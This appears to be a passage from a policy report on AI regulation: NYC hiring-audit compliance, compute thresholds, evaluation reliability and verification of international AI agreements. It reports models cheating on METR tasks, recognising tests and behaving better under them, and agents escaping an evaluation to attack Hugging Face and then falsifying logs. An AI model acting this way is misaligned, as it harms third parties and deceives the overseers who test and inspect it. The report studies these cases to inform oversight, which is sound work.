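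Technical research would help with part of this. It could make marks harder to remove, and it might produce a reliable way to detect unmarked content, which regulators now lack. But such a method may never exist, because developers are trying to make AI output resemble human work as closely as possible. A legislature that waited for one could wait indefinitely, and in the meantime would lose the disclosure that ordinary companies can already provide.

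### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 required much less from science. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions in the city unless they have had a bias audit done and given the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

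The main calculation divides one group's selection rate by another's. If a tool advances 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 45 of 200 female applicants (22.5%), the "impact ratio" for women is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, examined what employers did. In the study, 155 Cornell students searched for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. They covered 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each and looking at company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to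 ask whether the search had missed anything.

The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notice emailed to people after they applied.

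These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software slightly differently, and only one would need an audit. In practice the employer decides whether the law covers its use of a tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided the law does not apply to it or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

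Employers also have a reason not to publish. An audit that shows a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. A daily fine of $1,500 comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8.

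*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a later and larger collection of audits and gives a less favourable picture of the tools. Of the 116 audits it gathered, published up to November 2024, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The data also had serious weaknesses. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and at least one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data about the employer that posts it.

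Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, while the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%. The audit would report a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them belonged to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45 out of 150) to 63% (95 out of 150), and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. With the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

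Better auditing methods would therefore be useful. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers rent their tools, and the vendor holds the model and its training data. But two remedies would require no new technology. A legislature could place duties on vendors, though a single city often lacks the power to do so, and it could require employers to send their audits to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

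The city also enforced the law poorly, for similarly ordinary reasons. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who oversees public spending. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Enforcement also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

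The contrast between one problem and 17 shows that competent staff could do much better with existing methods. The city has since added some of that expertise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the enforcing agency announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The agency had also promised the Comptroller that it would interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would help it find out who is covered. But an employer can still avoid the law by giving the software a little less weight. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition that allows this, and only the city's lawmakers and rule-writers can change it.

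### Federal duties in the United States

Laws may be poorly implemented even when they bind government bodies and no company has to be caught. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University went through two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020 line by line, looking for public evidence that agencies had done what each line required. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of weak implementation.

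The researchers relied on public information, so an agency may have complied without publishing proof. But many of the duties were requirements to publish something. Agencies had to list how they used AI, and nearly half of those examined had not published a list, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. To write one, someone has to ask each office what software it runs. This requires staff who can recognise an AI system, but mostly a manager who treats the list as important.

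Officials can remove a duty even when it is technically workable. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people when AI was used on them and to offer them an opt-out, human review and a way to appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals, human oversight and the lists of AI systems but removed notice and the opt-out. Officials chose to drop the notice requirement, although telling someone that a computer helped to decide their case is very simple technically.

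Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers planning the largest training runs to report them to the government, along with safety test results and the steps they took to protect their models from theft. Reuel and colleagues found that the government had no way to check whether developers were leaving training runs out of their reports.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then some of the technical work it called for was complete. NIST had published a report on labelling and detecting synthetic content two months earlier. Even a perfect detector of training runs would not have prevented the revocation, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without anyone else's approval. A statute would have been harder to remove because Congress would have had to vote, but Congress has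 also weakened technically sound rules.

### The causes side by side

The table separates the technical gaps behind each failure from its other causes. For content marking, "failure" means only that the marks do not expose people who try to deceive.

| Failure | Technical causes | Institutional causes | Political causes | Would technical work have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU postponed its high-risk duties | No agreed tests for some requirements, such as robustness | Slow standards committee, late guidelines, unused substitutes | Pressure from companies and the EU's simplification agenda | Partly, and mainly through more expert drafters |
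| Content marks do not expose deception | People can remove watermarks, and unmarked AI content is hard to detect | Suppliers cannot control what users do with downloaded models | Minor | Partly, but a full solution may be impossible |
| Few employers published audits under Local Law 144 | Incomplete data and poor access for auditors, which weakened the audits that did appear | Employers judge whether the law applies, no public register, weak enforcement | Industry lobbying over the definition | No, though it would have made the audits better |
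| Researchers could not verify most of the 45 federal requirements | Minor | Agencies did not publish required documents, and some lacked capacity | Probably low priority | No |
| President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 | No way to verify reports of training runs, but this did not cause the revocation | The duties rested on an order and not a statute | Change of president | No |

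## Can regulators measure what AI systems can do?

Laws on frontier AI rely mainly on two measures. Training compute determines which developers have extra duties, and evaluations are supposed to show what those developers' models can do. Compute is easy to calculate but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Evaluations are much more directly related to danger, but two competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

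### Calculating training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training as the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition. They then perform about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change. This gives a simple estimate:

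*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers this formula as one way to check whether a model's training compute exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses an estimated 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared this simple estimate for Llama with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25 and found a difference of only about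 6%.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of almost 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of this size would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

The two methods use different information, so a regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues recommend this, and suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The two estimates typically agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. But the figures still come from developers, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent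 technical way to check them. This is one reason for the interest in monitoring chips and data centres.

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. An error of this size hardly matters, since nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly that threshold.

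Decisions about what to count can change the total far more. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, unless the examples are public. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, which leaves the merged model below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute for all ten counts, which puts the merged model above it, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Experiments could show how capable merged models tend to be, but officials would still have to decide which compute to count.

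### How a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplied by 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times.

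*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one capability scale, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. As a check, it also looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Those reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten times a year, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

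Gains compound, so a difference between annual rates becomes much larger over two years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |

In the last row, a developer could match a model from the top legal category using 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. Even at the slowest rate, after two years a developer that used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the 70-billion-parameter example, would match a model that had once taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but would still be below the threshold and have no duty to notify anyone.

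These averages may exaggerate what developers with small budgets can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. Developers replaced an older model design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, efficiency has improved more slowly for small training runs than the table implies. Progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that efficiency gains come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may automate relatively early.

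Efficiency gains let some capable models stay below a compute threshold, but growing budgets push more models over it. Training compute at the frontier has grown by four to five times a year, so after two years the largest training runs are 16 to 25 times bigger. A threshold that once covered a handful of models then covers many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with bounds ranging from 25 to 2,007 models across those dates. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

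Whether a training-compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A regulator that wants to study the newest models therefore needs a threshold that rises with the frontier. But a model that can help an amateur make a weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears, unless society develops defences. A regulator concerned with that danger needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and the EU would still have to choose between them even if it had better estimates of efficiency.

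### Distillation and compute spent after training

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of the legal threshold. If the Commission also counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 4 × 10^25. The Commission could reasonably leave it out, because one teacher can serve hundreds of students, and counting its training each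 time would put some quite weak models above the threshold. But without it, the total gives little indication of how capable the student is.

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute its user uses for each question, known as inference compute. With more of it, the model can reason for longer or make more attempts. If it solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts help most when the user can recognise a correct answer, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes.

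*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts and reason for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also surveyed existing threshold rules and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes any duty on inference.

According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because performance levels off until researchers find new methods. The essay still describes inference as a big challenge for thresholds. It suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained further to benefit from heavy inference. To apply that threshold, a regulator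 would have to test how much a given model benefits.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and argue that every other available measure does this worse. Developers already have to calculate their compute for budgeting, and because compute also tracks cost, the duties fall on companies that can afford them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts advising the state, lists similar strengths but concludes that training compute should not be used alone.

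The AI Act has ways to correct the threshold's errors. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, though the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took only about 10^24 FLOP to train. Designation is a weaker safeguard than the threshold because the developer of a model below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials or their scientific advisers have to notice the model themselves.

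The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. This would cut the number of models covered to a manageable level, but it would also exempt Llama 3.1 405B and any efficient newer model of the same size. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. Better research on efficiency would help the Commission choose a new figure, but it already has enough evidence to know that the present one, from 2023, is out of date.

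### What the EU requires of evaluations

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models above the threshold using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would be unacceptable.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous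 AI Tests Regulators*). A unit of this size has little alternative, which makes a good first filter for identifying those models more valuable.

Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model writes a working program to break into a computer, the tester has proved that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would probably fail a test that allowed one attempt and pass one that allowed 50. A regulator that wants comparable results therefore has to fix how much computing power the model can use, as well as the questions, and a malicious user with more money may still exceed that limit.

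### What recent tests have shown

METR's time horizons are among the most widely cited measures of AI capability. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by getting a passing result without doing the task as intended. Stricter scoring gave lower figures. METR did not consider the results robust. It also had few tasks of these lengths, so the higher figures depend heavily on extrapolation.

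Suppose a law applied extra controls to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit under the strictest scoring method and above it under the other two. More tasks would make each estimate more precise, but METR would still have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. Such runs give little evidence that the model could have done the work honestly, but they are good evidence that it can find flaws in the systems around it, which a regulator may have more reason to worry about.

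In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from the outside world. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The evaluation revealed a dangerous capability, but only because the agents attacked a real company.

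**Recognising a test.** A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked how likely each item was to be a test. If one item of each kind were picked at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Newer models may well do better.

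Good results are harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested, although recognition does not prove that the model will behave better. For example, if a model does something harmful in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see harm in only 1% of cases. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure. They would need more realistic tests, or records of how the model behaves in use.

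**Faulty benchmarks.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming skill, consists of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the full benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody could correct a score without knowing the size of both effects.

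Mathematics benchmarks have had errors too, although their answers are usually easier to check. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

In some fields, testers may not agree on the right answer. Pozniak and Sania found only 12 papers evaluating AI for foreign policy, and they explain why such evaluations are hard to design. Governments hide their intentions, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a negotiator had made a different offer. A government may also want security, trade and votes at home at once, so deciding what counts as success is partly political. Pozniak and Sania propose splitting diplomatic work into smaller tasks that experts can judge separately, with people combining the results. This would produce useful tests of tasks such as summarising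 a treaty, but it would not show whether the system's overall advice was wise.

Companies can identify and correct faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did. But in both cases the AI industry or a specialist organisation reported the faults, about a year and a half after the benchmark's release. A regulator that had written either benchmark into a rule would have needed staff who could find the errors and a quick legal way to replace the test.

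### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that these failures have a common cause. They begin with an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Once people know which number they will be judged by, they work to improve the number, and it stops measuring what it was meant to measure. A school ranked by exam results, for instance, may teach pupils little except how to pass exams.

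AI companies compete on published benchmarks and organise their development around them, so the benchmarks shape the products they are supposed to measure. Gasser and colleagues cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally been mixed into the training data. Meta's Llama 2 had similar problems. As a result, an outsider can't easily tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or just training on the test questions.

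Companies can also exploit a test deliberately. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI in one respect, because a model can learn to exploit a test without any engineer intending it. They conclude that better benchmarks can reduce the problem but never remove it.

Most evaluations leave the model's parameters fixed, so the claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way, with no person in between, is too strong. A score affects the model only if the developer later trains on the test or uses the result to choose between versions. A regulator can make both harder by keeping the questions secret, but secrecy helps much less against a model that recognises tests by their general style.

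Gasser and colleagues propose regularly checking the tests themselves. Regulators would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single overall score, since a model can become safer in one respect and worse in another. An oversight body would watch for signs that a measure has stopped working, such as sudden near-perfect scores, or benchmark results that improve while results in practice don't. Each major evaluation would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked. Evaluators with different incentives would check one another. Gasser and colleagues also want social scientists, lawyers and affected communities to help decide what counts as harm.

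One proposal would give more weight to procedure than to numerical targets. Its example is a social media platform that judges its AI by how long users stay, and so ends up promoting divisive content. Engineers, independent researchers and users would meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. They could notice problems that no one had thought to measure. But a company can dispute a panel's judgment more easily than a missed target, and a regulator that wants to impose a fine still has to prove a breach.

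One reply is that nearly all of this requires better and more independent measurement. To discover that a benchmark has stopped tracking real performance, someone must measure real performance in another way. Gasser and colleagues accept that measurement is useful, and they ask engineers to build systems whose internal workings outsiders can examine, which itself requires demanding research. They cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release were much less developed than tests before release. Bringing those monitoring methods up to the same level is largely technical work.

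Two of their own examples support this reply, because in both the solution was a second measurement by someone who did not depend on the first. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by fitting portable instruments to cars and measuring their emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the contractor had relied on a badly calibrated instrument and nobody had made an effective independent check.

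The essay's criticism applies most strongly to governments that let companies choose, run and report their own tests. More research money would not fix this if it went to the same companies. A law can require outside evaluators and protect their access, and a government can pay them so that they do not depend on the developer for their next contract. These are institutional decisions, but the evaluators would still need tests that a model cannot easily recognise as tests.

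If a sunset clause ends a test before anyone has a replacement, developers may be left with no enforceable standard. This risk is smaller for the compute threshold, because officials could choose a new number fairly quickly. An expiry date would have forced the Commission to decide whether 10^25 FLOP was still the right threshold before it began enforcing the rules.

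## Does an international agreement have to wait for new verification technology?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted governments to prepare mechanisms for later use, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and were not yet asking for a slowdown.

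The signatories believe the world currently "lacks" these tools, Fortune (2026) reported. They had a practical reason to turn to a government, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating although both would be better off if they did. The United States has the same problem with China. If it restrained its own companies, it would want a way to know that China was doing the same.

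Some supporters of the letter think that engineers must first build new ways to check what AI chips are doing, which could take most of a decade. Others think the two countries could use human inspectors to check on each other as soon as they wanted to.

### Twenty ways to govern AI hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or around AI chips that reports, proves or limits how their owners use them. In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed proposals for such mechanisms, along with simpler measures such as export controls and physical inspection. Of the 20 mechanisms he listed, seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. He rated each on a four-point scale, and gave some more than one rating because they come in simple and advanced versions.

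| Level | Meaning | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records | Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long |
| Near-term | Engineers still have work to do, but no basic research | Locating chips by signal delay | The time a chip takes to answer a known server limits how far away it can be |
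| Requires R&D | The idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | On-chip metering | A circuit on the chip counts the operations it performs |
| Speculative | Nobody has a clear plan for building it | Multiparty control | A large training run can start only after several governments have each approved it with a cryptographic key |

On-chip metering would greatly help an agreement that limits training compute, because it would replace the developer's own figures with a direct count. In one design, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari suspects that adequate protection against tampering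 would make the blocks larger.

Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100 chips. Nvidia designed these to find faults, not to stop an owner from hiding something, so Ansari considers them suitable only where the owner cooperates.

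A mechanism called proof of training would check a developer's account of a training run. The developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector then picks some of the intervals and repeats the training to see whether one saved copy leads to the next. The inspector needn't repeat much of the run. If 5% of the intervals are false, repeating 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). Researchers have described the basic method, but no version yet works securely at the scale of a frontier training run. Even a perfect version would not detect training on chips that the inspectors didn't know existed.

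Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Besides a multilateral treaty, he considers regulation within one country, agreements between two countries, and voluntary action by companies. A national regulator can rely largely on records that cloud companies already keep, and can order those companies to cut off a customer. A treaty body can't give such orders in another country, and has to assume that a government may be helping to hide a violation.

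The mismatch is smaller than Ansari's summary suggests. Of the six mechanisms he names as the core of a treaty's verification system, four require research and development: on-chip metering, proof of training, the supervising processor and built-in off-switches. Governments could already use physical inspection and some controls on the supply of chipmaking equipment. Fewer than half of the 20 mechanisms have a version that is ready now, and of those, only physical inspection verifies a claim directly.

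Physical inspection is not fully ready either. Ansari cites a scale of assurance for AI audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues. Its top level includes short-notice visits and tests designed to catch active deception, and they judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The ratings in the taxonomy are one person's assessment of published papers. Ansari took the more cautious view when his sources disagreed, and he notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret.

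Ansari takes his timetable from Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years, since companies keep running the old ones, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared, the system would be ready between late 2031 and spring 2034.

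Ansari believes there is also a deadline. Governments could require new functions in AI chips because very few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced ones. He suggests this leverage could fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make such chips and developers learn to spread training over scattered sites. These dates are rough judgments, but if the pessimistic one is right, almost any delay would make the new chips arrive too late.

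Ansari still recommends that governments act now, by regulating at home with the tools they have and starting to agree on common rules for registering chips and identifying cloud customers. He also advises them to fund the development of tools that haven't been built yet, rather than pass laws that assume those tools exist. He thinks holding back all regulation until an ideal treaty is possible would leave a dangerous gap while AI is advancing fastest.

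### What states could verify without a breakthrough

Ben Harack and his co-authors are more hopeful in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report on verification. They concluded that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. This is largely compatible with Ansari's finding. Ansari rates most of the missing treaty tools as requiring research and development, which is one level better than speculative, and such tools can still be several years away even when engineers know roughly how to build them.

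The Oxford conclusion also depends on cooperation and money. States would have to let inspectors, checking equipment or both into their data centres. Someone would have to develop the equipment, try hard to defeat it in tests, and install it widely enough to be useful. The report is good evidence that verification is achievable, but it doesn't show that a treaty signed this year could rely on verification.

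How much technology an agreement needs depends partly on how broad its rules are. If two countries agreed to shut down a data centre, electricity data would show whether they had done so. Ansari reports that satellite images and electricity data could already confirm the closure of a chip factory. If the countries instead agreed that the data centre could train models for medicine but not for hacking, power consumption would look much the same either way, so inspectors would need a far more precise tool or access to people who knew what the training was for. A broad ban is easier to check but also stops a lot of harmless work, which better verification technology would let governments allow.

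MIRI has drafted an agreement that relies on blunt restrictions. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) closer. MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that governments do not yet have the political will to do so.

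"Technically sufficient" is a judgment, since nobody has tried an agreement like this. MIRI wants AI development to stop, which gives it a motive to believe that stopping is feasible. But its position shows that people can work on verification full time and still regard politics as the main obstacle.

### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers published its proposal for whole-lab inspection a week after the letter. It accepts that privacy-preserving tools are not yet robust against a determined government. The inspections would work roughly like this:

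1. The two governments agree on what their AI companies may not do. For example, they could forbid AI systems to start training runs or to work alone beyond a set time. They could also limit post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills, to safety and to fields such as medicine.
2. The leading chipmakers hand over detailed records of the chips they have made and sold. Officials compare these with the computing power that known AI projects declare, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for anything missing.
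3. Each company connects the other country's inspectors to its internal systems. The inspectors can read messages, code and records of experiments, but can't change them or start anything.
4. The inspectors begin with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out whether these are prohibited research. AI systems help them search the records for signs of a violation.
5. Inspectors also work inside the offices and data centres, where they question employees and examine equipment.
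6. If a model has gained too much capability from post-training, the inspectors can block its release or rule out the kind of training that produced it.

The proposal would be easier to carry out than it sounds because the companies already do much of the monitoring. They keep logs of experiments to manage their computing budgets, and AI Frontiers claims that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records.

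Inspectors can also find out what a computing job is for, which is hard to learn from a chip. Training a permitted medical model may use the same amount of power and memory, for the same number of days, as a prohibited attempt to automate AI research. The engineers' messages and plans would usually show which is which. A company could tell its staff to write nothing down, but a project with hundreds of people is difficult to run that way, and any one of them might talk.

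AI Frontiers is less convincing when it says such inspections would "robustly" verify detailed limits. It gives no estimate of how many inspectors the system would need and no trial results. The inspectors would have to understand frontier AI research well enough to notice when an engineer's explanation made no sense, but few people do, and most of them work for the companies. Using a company's own AI agents to search its records would save time, but the company could influence what those agents find.

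Records can be false even when no employee has lied. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Those logs would have misled the company and any inspector who relied on them. Whole-lab inspection would work better with tamper-resistant records, which take technical work to develop.

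AI Frontiers expects whole-lab inspection to hold back AI development for many years, during which the two countries could develop more sophisticated verification. Its disagreement with the hardware researchers is therefore mostly about order. The sceptics it is answering want better tools before an agreement, while AI Frontiers would have them developed afterwards.

### Why a good classifier still needs inspectors

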